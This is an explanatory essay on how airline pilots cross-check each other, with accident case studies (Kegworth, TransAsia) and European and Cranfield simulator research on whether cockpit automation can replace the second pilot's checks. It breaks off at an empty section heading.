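# Cross-checking between a pilot and automation that share a task

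## How pilots check each other, and what changes when one of them is a machine

In a cross-check on an airliner's flight deck, one party verifies another's intended or completed action against the aircraft's state or the written procedure. Airliners fly with two pilots, and much of the second pilot's value comes from cross-checking. Engineers are now building automation that could take over some of that pilot's tasks. Such a machine can run a checklist and move a lever. The design of the procedure determines whether it can also take part in cross-checks and whether the remaining pilot can cross-check it.

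If an aircraft's left engine, engine 1, shows a dangerously high oil temperature in cruise, the crew follows the engine-shutdown checklist. They pull that engine's thrust lever back to idle and then turn off its master switch, which cuts the fuel. Cutting the fuel is a critical action, one that is hard to undo or dangerous if wrong. If the crew cuts the fuel to engine 2 by mistake, the aircraft has only the overheating engine left.

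### Pilot flying and pilot monitoring

At any moment one pilot is the pilot flying and the other is the pilot monitoring. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, defines both roles in its non-binding guidance for airlines, *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017). The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path. The pilot monitoring watches the path and the aircraft's systems, calls out deviations and intervenes if necessary, and usually also reads the checklists and handles the radio. The roles do not depend on rank. To swap them, one pilot assigns the role aloud and the other accepts it aloud. The pilot flying remains responsible for the path when the autopilot is on, and should avoid any task that distracts from it.

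Pilots used to call the second role "pilot not flying". The FAA's *AC 120-71A* (2003), which the 2017 guidance replaced, dropped that name because it "misses the point". Crew studies, accident data and pilots' own experience had all shown how much depended on that pilot as a monitor. Anyone planning to put a machine in the second seat could also overlook monitoring if they list only the second pilot's physical tasks.

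### Three ordinary cross-checks

The simplest cross-check is a callout and its reply. On approach, an instrument marked in dots shows how far the aircraft is above or below the glidepath, the sloping line down to the runway. In the FAA's example, the pilot monitoring calls "1-dot high", and the pilot flying answers "correcting" and brings the aircraft back to the glidepath. The reply confirms that the pilot flying heard the call and suggests that they are still fit to act on it. If the pilot flying doesn't respond to two challenges in a row, the airline's procedure may have the pilot monitoring take control and abandon the landing. The pilot flying also checks the pilot monitoring, for example by pointing out that they forgot to arm an autopilot mode and asking them to correct it.

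Pilots usually set up the aircraft from memory, in a fixed sequence called a flow, and then use a challenge-and-response checklist to confirm the most important items. One pilot reads "Autobrake", and the other looks at the selector and answers with the setting it shows, such as "RTO" (rejected take-off). The FAA prefers such answers to "set" or "checked", which give the pilot reading the checklist less to compare with the panel. A pilot can say "checked" without looking, or after seeing only what they expected to see. For critical items, such as the flaps and landing gear before landing, both pilots should verify the setting.

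With an engine control the confirmation comes before anything moves. SmartCockpit's *ECAM Philosophy*, a set of training slides for the Airbus A330 and A340, gives the sequence (ECAM is the Airbus display that shows failures and the checklists for them). For the engine master switch it runs like this:

1. The pilot monitoring puts a hand on the switch and asks "Confirm?"
2. The pilot flying checks the intended action and answers "Confirm".
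3. The pilot monitoring turns the switch.

The two pilots swap roles for the thrust lever. The pilot flying holds the lever and asks for confirmation, because moving it may change the flight path, and the pilot monitoring checks and answers. Boeing's practice appears to be similar. B777 Wiki's *FIRE ENG L, R*, an unofficial copy of the Boeing 777's engine-fire checklist, has the word "Confirm" before the steps for the thrust lever, the fuel control switch and the fire switch, even though pilots perform these steps from memory and in a hurry.

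### Before, during and after the act

Which errors a cross-check can still stop depends on when it happens. Airlines teach a routine called Verbalize, Verify, Monitor. *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, by Shively, Lachter and colleagues, describes the steps. A pilot states an intention, a colleague verifies it against the crew's goal, and both watch the result after the action.

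Checking the intention before anything moves can catch a wrong decision while there is nothing to undo, such as choosing the wrong engine, acting on the right engine too early, or using a checklist that does not fit the failure. It cannot catch a pilot who then reaches for a different control from the one agreed on. The Airbus sequence reduces that risk because the pilot already has a hand on the switch when asking for confirmation, so the other pilot approves the actual control as well as the words.

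Checking an action as it happens catches the slips that remain. An alert colleague may stop a thrust lever partway because it takes time to move, but a switch flips so quickly that there is almost no time to intervene.

Checking the result of an action reveals skipped steps and commands that had no effect. Because this check comes after the action, it can only shorten the time the aircraft spends in the wrong state. That is as good as prevention if a wrong flap setting is found at the gate, but it may be far too late if fuel has been cut to the only healthy engine. Some errors also stay hidden for a while after the action. The FAA notes this problem with autopilot modes that a pilot arms before they take effect.

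The crash of TransAsia Flight GE235 near Taipei in 2015 shows how little time can separate the first two checks, on what a pilot intends and on what he does. According to AVweb's *TransAsia ATR-72 Stalled After Engine Failure*, an electrical fault had feathered the propeller of engine 2, turning its blades edge-on to the air so that they gave no thrust. The pilot flying announced that he would pull back engine 1, and the pilot monitoring replied, "Wait a second cross check". AINonline's *Report Says TransAsia Pilot Shut Down Wrong Engine* (2015) says the pilot flying went ahead "despite" this warning. But the official chronology, quoted in Code7700's *Case Study TransAsia GE235*, shows that the lever had already come back from 75 degrees to 66 by the time of the warning, so the pilot monitoring was checking an action that had already begun.

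About twenty seconds later the pilot flying pulled the same lever back to 49 degrees while the pilot monitoring was confirming aloud that engine 2 had flamed out. Code7700 recounts that the pilot flying said "okay" but left the engine 1 lever where it was. The crew had correctly identified the failed engine, but one of them was reducing power on the working one. They then shut that engine down, the aircraft stalled, and 43 of the 58 people on board died. Investigators also found gaps in the airline's training, so the failed cross-check is only part of the explanation. After the Taipei accident, the German broadcaster DW recalled that the pilots of British Midland Flight 92 had also shut down the wrong engine before crashing near Kegworth in England in 1989.

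### How questioning a colleague became part of the job

Early airline captains worked largely alone, and captains kept those habits even after aircraft became complex enough to need a crew. By the 1970s, jet engines and better avionics had made mechanical failure a much rarer cause of accidents, and most new accidents were traced to the crew. Shively and colleagues cite two accidents that changed opinion. United 173 ran out of fuel, and Eastern 401 crashed while its crew was preoccupied with a faulty landing-gear indicator. A 1979 simulator study by H. P. Ruffell Smith then suggested that a crew's performance correlated with how its captain led and communicated.

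In the 1980s industry and government turned this into a training discipline, now called crew resource management (CRM), which means using all available information, equipment and people to fly safely and efficiently. The first courses borrowed from business-school seminars on personality and leadership style, and pilots did not much like them. Over the next two decades the emphasis moved to behaviour that an instructor can see and grade in a simulator alongside technical skill.

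Crew resource management (CRM) changed cross-checking mainly by making it more acceptable for one pilot to question another. CRM assumes that every pilot makes errors, so pointing one out carries less stigma. It trains crew members to volunteer information and captains to listen, in the spirit of "what is right, not who is right". The FAA advises airlines to state explicitly that a pilot who sees a colleague omit a required action must tell that colleague.

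The pilot monitoring on the TransAsia flight spoke up within moments. But permission to question an action helps little once the lever is already moving, so the order of the steps matters as much as how the crew treat each other.

### The same step, done two ways

Two proposals would leave one pilot alone at the controls. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), this would happen during cruise while the other pilot rests. In single-pilot operations (SiPO), it would last the whole flight. European rules require at least two pilots for large airliners. A study for EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, could not sufficiently demonstrate that eMCO in present cockpits would be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. Cross-checks were among the concerns.

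Both ideas depend on better cockpit automation, such as an intelligent assistant, which carries out or recommends tasks a second pilot would otherwise do. While an autopilot holds a path the pilots have selected, an intelligent assistant might work through the engine-shutdown checklist and move the thrust lever itself. Saunders, Blundell and colleagues tested a prototype of this kind in a simulator (*Principles for 'intelligent assistant' systems in future flight deck design*, 2026). Pilots who flew with it wanted cross-checks on both its actions and their own, so that they would work with it collaboratively rather than by "action and response".

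The paper contrasts collaborative teaming with action-and-response sequencing but doesn't define the difference. Here, collaborative teaming means that, in a shared task, the pilot and the machine each announce their own steps, confirm the other's, and can question them. In action-and-response sequencing, one party acts and the other reacts, without the two first agreeing on the step.

Under collaborative teaming, the intelligent assistant responds to the overheating engine by announcing "thrust lever one to idle" and showing the oil temperature that prompted the step. The pilot looks at the reading and the lever, answers "confirm", and watches the lever move back. The assistant reports that the lever has reached idle, and the pilot checks on the engine instruments that thrust has fallen on the left side only. The pilot can ask for the reason or refuse at any point. The roles can also be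 reversed, so that the pilot takes hold of a lever and names it, and the assistant checks that it matches the failed engine before confirming.

Under action-and-response sequencing, the assistant detects the same temperature and pulls the lever back. The pilot sees it move, looks for the reason, and then either leaves it there or pushes it forward again. The pilot can check only the action or its result. That may be tolerable at idle, since the change is easy to reverse. But the next step on the checklist cuts the fuel, and the pilot would then be reacting to an engine that had already stopped. Two human pilots can also work this way, and the TransAsia pilots' first exchange over engine 1 followed the same sequence.

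Announcing a step is not enough to make it collaborative. If the assistant names the lever and moves it ten seconds later unless somebody intervenes, the pilot's silence may mean agreement or that the pilot was talking to air traffic control.

The argument for acting before cross-checking is that it saves time. Airbus describes an engine fire in which the crew took 51 seconds after the alert to set the thrust lever to idle, and 2 minutes and 27 seconds to complete the fire procedure. A machine acting on the alert alone could have been much quicker. But the engine's indications looked normal, which may be why the crew waited, and such conflicting evidence is also a good reason to get a second opinion before shutting an engine down.

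### Two checks to design

Two human pilots check each other in roughly the same way. Both can see the levers and hear each other, both have trained on the same procedures, and either can ask "which engine?" When an intelligent assistant replaces one of them, the pilot's check of the machine and the machine's check of the pilot need different equipment, and a designer can easily provide for one check and forget the other.

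In present practice, pilots check the automation and each other, but apart from warning systems, the automation does not check them. The FAA mentions a routine called Confirm, Activate, Monitor, Intervene that crews use to catch errors in the use of the autopilot. Shively and colleagues argue that monitoring has to run in both directions when a teammate is automated. The pilot needs to see the machine's reasoning and know that it is working as intended, and the machine needs data on what the pilot is doing. This is a design proposal, since they reason by analogy with human crews and report no experiment. It is hard to dispute in the case of the wrong engine, because if either the pilot or the assistant selects engine 2, only the other can catch the mistake.

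A pilot can see a human colleague reach for a lever, which shows that the colleague is about to act, on which control, and when. A machine sends its command electronically, so the pilot gets no sign of it until something moves. The designer therefore has to add a visible or audible signal of what the machine is about to do, early enough for the pilot to compare it with the engine instruments and object if something is wrong.

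The machine has the opposite problem when it checks the pilot, because it can't detect what the pilot intends to do. A sensor on the thrust lever registers a change only once the lever has begun to move, which is about when the TransAsia pilot monitoring intervened. For the assistant to check earlier, the pilot must declare the step in a form it can register, or a sensor must detect the pilot's hand on the control. The assistant also needs a way to reach a pilot who is busy or certain of being right. CRM training had to give junior pilots the courage to speak up. A machine doesn't need it, as Shively and colleagues observe, but somebody still has to make sure that the pilot listens.

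## What is lost when the second pilot's check is removed

The Dutch and German aerospace centres, NLR and DLR, carried out EASA's study of eMCO between 2022 and 2025, running two simulator experiments and writing a risk assessment. Neither simulator had an intelligent assistant, so the work provides little evidence of how well a machine could check a pilot. It does show some of the errors a lone pilot makes in a present-day cockpit and how those errors are discovered.

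### A lone pilot chooses a closed airport

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the larger experiment. In September 2024, nine crews each flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. After a briefing, the captain left the cockpit and the other pilot, usually a senior first officer, flew alone. The captains stayed awake in a briefing room or coffee bar until the pilot flying pressed a call button, and were back in their seats within about four minutes. The procedure barred them from acting or joining in decisions until 15 minutes after the call, to simulate sleep inertia, the grogginess and impaired thinking that follow waking.

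In the medical scenario, a passenger fell ill as the aircraft passed Lisbon on its way from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires. The researchers, playing the cabin crew, called four times to report that the passenger was dizzy, then unconscious, then better, and finally so ill that a doctor on board wanted to land as soon as possible. Meanwhile, the wind at Lisbon worsened until the airport closed, and the researchers handed the pilot flying a notice of the closure.

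Three of the nine pilots flying chose a diversion airport before their captains returned. Two chose Seville, and their captains agreed. The third chose Lisbon because he had overlooked the closure. His captain also missed it at first and asked air traffic control for headings to Lisbon. The captain then led the crew through FORDEC, a routine in which pilots go over the facts, options, risks and benefits before they decide. While explaining what had happened so far, the pilot flying realised that Lisbon was shut. The crew went to Faro instead, which added only a few minutes.

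The captain helped catch the error without spotting it himself, by giving the pilot flying a reason to go through the facts aloud. A machine that compared the chosen airport with the list of closed ones would have caught this mistake sooner. It might not have caught a poor choice between two open airports, where a colleague's questions are harder to replace.

In the hydraulic scenario, on the way from Munich to San Francisco, one hydraulic system overheated over the North Atlantic and another lost its fluid just as the captain sat down again. The pilots flying worked through the resulting checklists alone, and all nine switched off the correct pumps. They read the items aloud and looked carefully at the hydraulic display before pressing a switch, which is about as close as one person can get to challenge and response. Their median rating for mental demand was 7.9 on a scale from 0 to 10,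 compared with 3.0 in the medical scenario, and two pilots rated it 10.

One pilot accidentally disconnected the autopilot seconds after the first hydraulic failure. He noticed because the warning system sounded a second time, and he promptly re-engaged the autopilot. In this case, an existing alert replaced the second pilot's check because designers had foreseen the error and the aircraft can detect it.

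Niedermeier and Buch give two different counts of how often crews changed the lone pilot's decision after the captain returned. Their crew-by-crew tables list eight airports that the pilot flying picked while the captain was away or still barred from deciding, and the crews later changed four of them. Their discussion of the separate scenarios counts only the six decisions made before the captain was back in his seat, of which the crews changed two.

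A change of airport doesn't prove that the original choice was wrong or that the new one was better. After the hydraulic failure, three crews calculated their landing distance without the thrust reversers, which help to slow the aircraft on the runway and were still working. This made every nearby runway appear too short, so the remaining option was London, about an hour further on. The researchers could not establish whether the crews had left the reversers out on purpose, as a safety margin, or had forgotten to select them. If they forgot, a second pilot was present for the final decision and did not catch the mistake.

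### Decide alone, or wait

A pilot with nobody to ask can decide alone or wait, and the A350 runs show that either choice has drawbacks. In one run, the pilot flying continued towards Iceland so that his captain could take part in the decision, although the display showed an instruction to land as soon as possible and the British airports were getting further away. A pilot alone with an overheating engine 1 would face the same choice. He could cut the fuel at the master switch with nobody to confirm that he had the right engine, or leave the engine running until his colleague was fit to check.

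Pilots can also be reluctant to call a resting colleague back. In the medical scenario, four pilots called the captain after the first or second message from the cabin, expecting that they would soon be busy. The other five waited for the final message, when a diversion was inevitable. Some said afterwards that they would have waited even longer on a real flight, because a needless call spoils the captain's rest and can upset the plan for the whole flight. Asking a colleague in the next seat takes only a few words, but pilots will probably ask less often and later if they have to wake the captain to do it.

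In five of the nine medical runs and six of the nine hydraulic runs, the captains started helping before the 15 minutes were up. The pilots flying therefore had more help than planned, and the experiment may understate how hard it is to fly alone for that long.

The lack of a comparison group is a bigger limitation. No crew faced these events with both pilots working from the start, so the results cannot show how often an ordinary crew would also have headed for Lisbon. Niedermeier and Buch therefore present their observations as possible hazards and do not estimate how likely they are.

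### An engine fire just after waking

The other experiment came closer to the engine-shutdown checklist. Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, had hoped to have ten crews each fly twice in an A320 simulator in Braunschweig, but they found five, who each flew once. The pilots arrived at three in the morning. During cruise the captain flew while the first officer slept in the cockpit, with electrodes on his face to record whether he was asleep.

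For three crews, air traffic control announced 67 minutes into the first officer's rest that the destination had closed. The procedure then required waking the first officer, and engine 2 caught fire three minutes after the announcement. For the other two crews, the first officer rested for the planned two and a half hours, and the fire broke out 40 minutes after the rest ended. Fischer and colleagues timed each step from the fire warning onwards.

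| Average minutes from fire warning to | Rest cut short (3 crews) | Rest completed (2 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Thrust lever at idle | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Fire button pushed | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| First extinguisher released | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Second extinguisher released | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Warning cleared | 6.1 | 2.3 |

Both groups reached the second extinguisher in about the same time. Much of the gap in the last row comes from one crew that took 11 minutes, and Fischer and colleagues do not consider that step time-critical. On these figures the two groups handled the fire equally well, though with five crews only a very large difference would have been detectable.

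That is mildly reassuring about sleep inertia, but it is almost no evidence about the effects of being alone, because in every run the first officer was awake and in the cockpit before the fire began. In the two interrupted crews with usable sleep recordings, the first officer had been awake for about four minutes. Four of the five crews then did the checklist in the normal way, with the first officer cross-checking the captain's actions.

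In the remaining crew, one of those whose rest ended early, the first officer judged himself unfit to act. The captain did both jobs and cross-checked himself as best he could. He completed the checklist, though he said it took more effort. Timings are a poor measure of what he had lost, because a pilot who checks himself need not be slower. But his check isn't independent, so it can fail for the same reason as the action. If the captain had mistakenly believed that engine 1 was burning, he would have reached for the controls of engine 1 and then confirmed that they were the right ones.

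Bringing the second pilot back into the cockpit doesn't immediately restore the cross-check. Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, note that crews in the A320 experiment had difficulty working as a crew again after one pilot's rest was interrupted. That pilot had just woken and had missed more than an hour of the flight. The researchers had given the crews no set procedure for briefing each other, which may explain part of the difficulty.

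The A350 crews did have such a procedure but often skipped it. They completed a handover briefing in six of the nine medical runs and only three of the nine hydraulic runs, where there was more to explain. Yet in both scenarios, the returning captains rated their own awareness of the situation higher than the pilots flying rated theirs. Some said that the aircraft's status pages had brought them up to date quickly. Others pointed out that these pages show the aircraft's present state but not what the colleague has already done about it. A pilot needs to know both to check the next step on a shutdown checklist.

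### The same failures with two pilots, one resting, or one alone

NASA and the FAA had already compared lone pilots with full crews facing the same failures, which neither European experiment did. *An Assessment of Reduced Crew and Single Pilot Operations in Commercial Transport Aircraft Operations* (Bailey, Kramer, Etherington and colleagues, 2017) describes the study, in which 36 airline pilots, forming 18 crews, flew a Boeing 737-800 simulator with motion. The study compared three arrangements: two pilots at the controls, one at the controls with a colleague resting, and one pilot with no colleague on board. The pilots flew normal flights and flights with failures, including lost hydraulics, lost generators and unreliable airspeed readings.

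Pilots flying alone reported significantly more workload than two-pilot crews and rated safety and their own performance significantly lower. The pilots still overcame the failures in every arrangement.

Supporters and opponents of smaller crews can both use this result. It shows that one trained pilot can usually land a damaged 737, which fits what the A350 pilots did after losing their hydraulics. But a cross-check is most useful on the rare flight where a pilot makes a serious mistake, and 18 crews are far too few to study such flights. If a lone pilot shut down the wrong engine once in a thousand engine failures, that mistake would almost certainly not occur in an experiment of this size. The drop in workload margin also matters, because pilots under pressure have less attention for checking their own work.

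### Ten situations that need a substitute

Since experiments of this size cannot measure rare errors, the European researchers also reasoned through the flight case by case. Zon and Roelen take 25 scenarios that a crew might meet and ask what changes when one pilot is resting. For ten of them they conclude that, all else being equal, the flight can be as safe as with two pilots only if an aircraft system or a procedure takes over the cross-check:

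- unexpected deviations in airspeed, heading, altitude or attitude, the aircraft's pitch and bank
- deliberate changes to the flight path, whether for strategic reasons, to avoid dangerous weather or to avoid airspace that has closed
- a system malfunction, a fuel leak or an engine failure

According to the paper, the substitute for the second pilot must provide a check and also help the pilot work out what to do in the four unexpected deviations and the system malfunction. This help is needed because one fault can set off several warnings and make the right procedure hard to recognise.

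In Zon and Roelen's account of an engine failure, which covers the steps in the engine 1 example, the pilot has to recognise that an engine has failed, identify which one, and carry out the procedure for that type of failure. They expect the aircraft to give clear indications, prompt each step and guide the pilot's hand to the right control, but they still list engine failure among the ten. A pilot can learn the next step from a prompt, but not that he has just done something else or that he chose the wrong procedure to begin with.

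The resting pilot cannot quickly restore the missing check. In earlier research, sleep inertia lasted up to 35 minutes, and Zon and Roelen advise against letting pilots take the controls or join in decisions immediately after waking. They also doubt that pilots would observe a fixed waiting time in an emergency, given how the A350 captains had behaved.

Zon and Roelen want any substitute for the second pilot's check to protect against slips, lapses and mistakes at least as well as a second pilot does. They think an aircraft system could check some predictable tasks, but certainly not every task and decision with present technology. For the rest, the pilot would have to check his own work, which has the weakness already described. They found no technical or procedural solution that would make up for the missing cross-check.

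Niedermeier and Buch list three ways to handle irreversible actions. The pilot can put off the action until the colleague is fit, an automated system can check or approve it first, or the aircraft can perform it automatically, as when an engine shuts itself down and puts out its own fire. Only the second gives a pilot in a hurry a cross-check. Full automation prevents the pilot's slip, but nobody can question the machine's diagnosis unless the designer gives the pilot a chance to do so.

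The assessment rests on small experiments, interviews, a survey and earlier literature, so its ten scenarios are a reasoned list and do not rank the risks. The manufacturers also withheld the details of the systems they plan, and Zon and Roelen repeatedly write that they cannot estimate how effective these systems would be. Their verdict on present cockpits therefore leaves open whether a better one could make eMCO safe enough. EASA has concluded that the benefit of new cockpit technology should first be proven with two pilots on board.

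### Who notices that the pilot is unwell?

A lone pilot also has no colleague to notice from a late or odd reply that he is ill or exhausted. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites American accident data from the 1980s. On scheduled airline flights, a pilot became incapacitated 51 times, and each time the other pilot recovered the aircraft. On charter and other on-demand flights, there were 32 such cases and 32 deaths, all of them on flights with a single pilot. The contrast exaggerates the danger for a future single-pilot jet, because small charter aircraft of that period had much less automation than a modern airliner, but it still fairly illustrates what happens when nobody can take over.

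Complete collapse is rare, but milder impairment seems to be common. For *Report on pilot incapacitation management*, Roelen, Simons and colleagues (2024) ran an online survey through European airlines and pilot unions and kept about 6,300 responses. From these, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck calculate that pilots noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours. This figure is uncertain because the survey didn't define the term, many pilots counted tiredness, and pilots who had seen a case may have been more likely to respond.

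Tiredness may be the more likely problem for a pilot alone at night. In the A320 experiment, four of the five captains reported high fatigue while their first officers slept, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off. They could not have coffee or snacks under the simulator's rules, which probably made the fatigue worse.

A human pilot can take minutes to notice that a colleague is incapacitated. Zon and Roelen cite a 1971 simulation in which one pilot pretended to be subtly incapacitated. The other took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to notice, with an average of a minute and a half. Designers can use these times as a benchmark for automatic detection. No single instrument that Zon and Roelen examined could detect every form of incapacitation, and a system that watches for illogical inputs has little to check during a long cruise, when a healthy pilot may touch nothing.

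### Two pilots can miss it too

Accident records show that a second pilot does not reliably catch errors. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed 37 major airline accidents in which the crew's actions had played a part. Its *Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers, 1978 through 1990* (1994) identified 302 errors, 70 of which were failures to monitor or challenge somebody else's error. At least one such failure occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. The captain was flying in more than 80 per cent of the cases, so the pilot who needed to speak up was usually the junior one.

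The NTSB looked only at accidents, so its figures leave out flights on which a first officer said "wrong engine" and everyone landed safely. Without those flights, the figures cannot show how often cross-checks fail.

For *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (2010), Dismukes and Berman sat behind the pilots on 60 ordinary airline flights and noted every departure from procedure. They counted 899, or about 15 per flight. Of these, 194 concerned checklists and 391 concerned monitoring, mostly callouts that came late or not at all. Pilots sometimes answered a checklist item without looking at the control it referred to. The crews caught only about 18 per cent of all deviations.

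Most of the deviations did no harm, which partly explains them. A pilot who has found the same switch in the right position a thousand times stops really seeing it, and because the flight goes well anyway, nothing corrects the habit. Interruptions and competing tasks explain the rest. The 18 per cent means that the cross-check pilots actually perform, which an intelligent assistant would replace, is patchier than the one in the manual. But it should not be read as the chance that a colleague will catch a serious error, since pilots may let a late callout pass and still object to a hand on the wrong fuel switch. Repetition would not degrade a machine's checks, though the pilot might come to trust them too readily.

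### Kegworth, 1989

On 8 January 1989 a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737-400 as it climbed from London towards Belfast. The aircraft shook, and smoke reached the cockpit. The two pilots had working engine instruments and enough height to have time to think. According to the official report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (1990), the captain took control and asked which engine was giving trouble. The first officer replied, "It's the le... it's the right one." The captain told him to throttle back the right engine.

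The missing check was a comparison with the engine instruments before anyone moved a lever. According to the investigators, the pilots did not take in what the instruments showed, and reacted too early and contrary to their training. The captain's question and the first officer's answer were a cross-check only in form. The captain had no firm diagnosis of his own to compare with the answer, so he did not challenge the first officer's hesitation.

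When the pilots throttled the right engine back to idle, the noise and shuddering from the damaged left engine happened to stop. Both pilots took this as proof that they had found the fault, and they shut down the healthy engine. Later the captain began to review the indications they had seen, but a radio call interrupted him and he did not finish. Passengers and three of the cabin crew had seen flames coming from the left engine, but nobody told the pilots. The left engine lost thrust on the final approach when the pilots tried to increase its power, and 47 of the 126 people on board died.

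Checking the result of an action can make a wrong decision look right. In the engine 1 checklist, a falling oil temperature or a smoother ride after the thrust lever moves is weak evidence that the pilot chose the right engine. The pilot or the machine still has to check the choice against the indications for both engines before cutting the fuel.

### Taipei, 2015

On TransAsia Flight 235, the request for a cross-check came too late, but Taiwan's Aviation Safety Council found in its official report (2016) that the crew had gone wrong earlier. The airline's procedure required them to identify the failed engine before taking any action, and they did not do so. They also departed from the written procedure for an engine failure at take-off.

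An earlier warning had also gone unheeded. During the take-off run, the pilot monitoring called out that the system that automatically manages engine power after a failure had not armed. Under the aircraft's procedures, the crew should have abandoned the take-off. The pilot flying decided to continue, and the system armed shortly afterwards. The investigators found that the airline had not given its crews a clear written instruction to stop in that case, so the pilot monitoring had little written support if he wanted to insist on stopping.

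The pilot flying could carry on without answering either this warning or the later request for a cross-check. Seconds before the crash, he noticed the error himself and said he had pulled back the wrong throttle.

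## A simulator trial of automation that ran an engine-shutdown checklist on a timer

The European simulators had no machine that could take over the absent pilot's checklist. Saunders and colleagues, from Cranfield University and the engine maker Rolls-Royce, built a simple one and published their trial in *The Aeronautical Journal* in April 2026. In their scenario, the pilot monitoring was incapacitated and engine 1 showed a high oil temperature. The automation worked through the engine-shutdown checklist while the remaining pilot flew. It gave the pilot a few seconds to object before each step but did not wait for an answer.

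### How the system worked

The researchers first divided the checklist into tasks for the pilot flying, the pilot monitoring and the aircraft, and noted whether the crew confirms each step by sight, voice or touch. The four pilots who later tested the system helped with this work. They advised that the machine should keep to the checklist and leave wider decisions to the human, and they thought turning off an engine's master switch was too significant to leave to the machine alone. They also estimated how long each step takes, and the researchers based the machine's timing on those estimates.

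The trial used Cranfield's Future Systems Simulator, a fixed cockpit with touchscreens, two sidesticks and motorised thrust levers, set up as an Airbus A330. A run went like this:

1. A script raised the oil temperature of the left engine until the simulated aircraft gave a warning.
2. A display sounded an alert and showed the shutdown checklist, with unfinished items in amber.
3. The item the machine was about to perform turned white, and a countdown of 5 to 10 seconds started.
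4. If the pilot did nothing, the script performed the step, the item turned green, and the machine moved on to the next one.

In some runs a recorded voice read out the actions and the time remaining. In others the physical thrust lever moved when the script reduced thrust. The script reacted to a fault it had created itself and made no diagnosis. The paper reports no run in which the script selected the wrong engine.

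The machine would act when the countdown ended unless the pilot vetoed the action. But any intervention switched the whole system off, so a pilot who only wanted to delay cutting the fuel lost the machine's help with everything else. A human colleague who is told to wait can pause at that item.

### Four pilots, alone in the cockpit

All four pilots were captains, and they averaged 5,475 flying hours. Two were military pilots, one was a commercial and test pilot, and one was a private pilot. Three had flown Airbus types. The researchers describe only one as a commercial pilot, so the group's reactions are weak evidence of how airline crews would react.

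After a 30-minute briefing, each pilot flew alone in cruise near London Heathrow. In one set of scenarios, the pilot sat at the controls and shared the checklist with the machine. In the other, the pilot was out of the seat while the machine worked, and then had to find out what it had done. A recall function could list the machine's actions and when it took them.

Two pilots flew six scenarios each, three in the seat and three out of it, and tried the display, the voice and the moving levers separately. The other two pilots flew eight each because they also tried the cues in combination. Saunders and colleagues call the first pair a control group, but both pairs used the automation. The paper reports no comparison with the software's manual mode.

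After each scenario, a researcher interviewed the pilot for about 20 minutes, and all the findings come from these interviews. The paper's introduction mentions satisfaction scores, but the results contain none.

### Nobody to confirm the switch

The pilots missed having the exchange that normally comes before anyone moves an engine control. One said that with a colleague they would have named the throttle and had it confirmed before moving it, but with the machine they could not even be sure that an action was complete. Another pointed out that crews never move a critical or guarded switch without confirmation, so this pilot kept watching in case the machine was "about to turn the wrong engine".

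This pilot cross-checked the machine as far as the display allowed but had no one to check the pilot's own actions, remarking, "I've got nobody to confirm it, so hopefully I've got that correct". The wish for checks in both directions and the contrast with "action and response" come from comments like these. The contrast is in the researchers' own summary, which does not make clear how many of the four pilots shared the view.

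A separate problem arose because the machine did some of the checklist items and left the rest to the pilot, including the fuel switch and the calls to air traffic control. One pilot complained of not knowing when to step in and of "picking up half a drill". Another watched a countdown reach zero, saw nothing happen, and only then realised that the pilot had to do that step. The display used the same timer for the machine's steps and the pilot's. A pilot who mistook the fuel switch for one of the machine's steps could leave an overheating engine running, thinking the machine had already shut it down.

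The pilots had asked for a human part in the fuel step. Leaving the switch to the pilot kept the machine from cutting the fuel alone, but the pilot then had to cut it alone, so there was still no cross-check. The paper does not specify exactly which steps the machine kept in each set of scenarios. The script could move the master switch, and the researchers call the out-of-seat version fully autonomous.

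### The right step at the wrong moment

An airliner in cruise is usually too high to stay level on one engine. The reference article *Driftdown Procedure* describes how the crew sets maximum continuous thrust on the working engine, uses the rudder to stop the aircraft yawing towards the failed one, and lets the aircraft descend as slowly as it can. A companion article, *Engine Failure in Cruise*, puts control of the aircraft, including a descent if it cannot hold its altitude, before the drills for the failed engine.

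In the trial, the aircraft started at an altitude it could not hold on one engine, but the automation's sequence did not include setting maximum continuous thrust (MCT) before the shutdown. One pilot found the aircraft sinking from its assigned altitude before they had arranged a descent with air traffic control. "It took a long time for us to set MCT," the pilot said.

The automation can move the correct lever too early. If it had prompted the pilot with "thrust lever one to idle, confirm?", the pilot could have answered "not yet" and set the thrust on engine 2 first. A countdown doesn't handle this kind of objection well, particularly when the pilot can object only by switching the system off.

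The pilots also disagreed with the priorities built into the automation. The researchers had chosen the timing partly to save the engine from damage, but the pilots wanted to deal with the descent, the radio and the lost electrical generator first, and saw no need to hurry the shutdown. One pilot would have overruled the checklist, saying, "I'd rather leave that engine running." An overheating engine may still provide thrust that the aircraft needs, for example to clear high ground. Starting the shutdown automatically in effect took away a decision that the designers meant to leave to the pilot.

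### Less to do, more to watch

The pilots generally liked having the machine carry out the shutdown because it reduced their workload, but following the checklist still took some effort. In a normal crew, the pilot flying manages the descent while the pilot monitoring runs the checklist. In the trial, one pilot complained, "Now I can't be PF because I'm reading the ECAM", meaning that watching the checklist display left no attention for the job of pilot flying. The same pilot said that someone listening to the voice and following the checklist could easily miss that the descent was not armed in the autopilot.

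The approval and the complaint are compatible because the machine took over steps that the pilot would have performed by hand, but the pilot then had to supervise them. Saunders and colleagues did not measure workload or record how well the pilots flew, so the interviews cannot show whether the pilots gained overall.

Pilots can feel a lever move without looking at it, which might make the automation easier to supervise. But the researchers thought the simulator's clutch mechanism also needed redesigning so that pilots could keep their hands on the controls without disrupting the automation.

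### How long should the machine wait?

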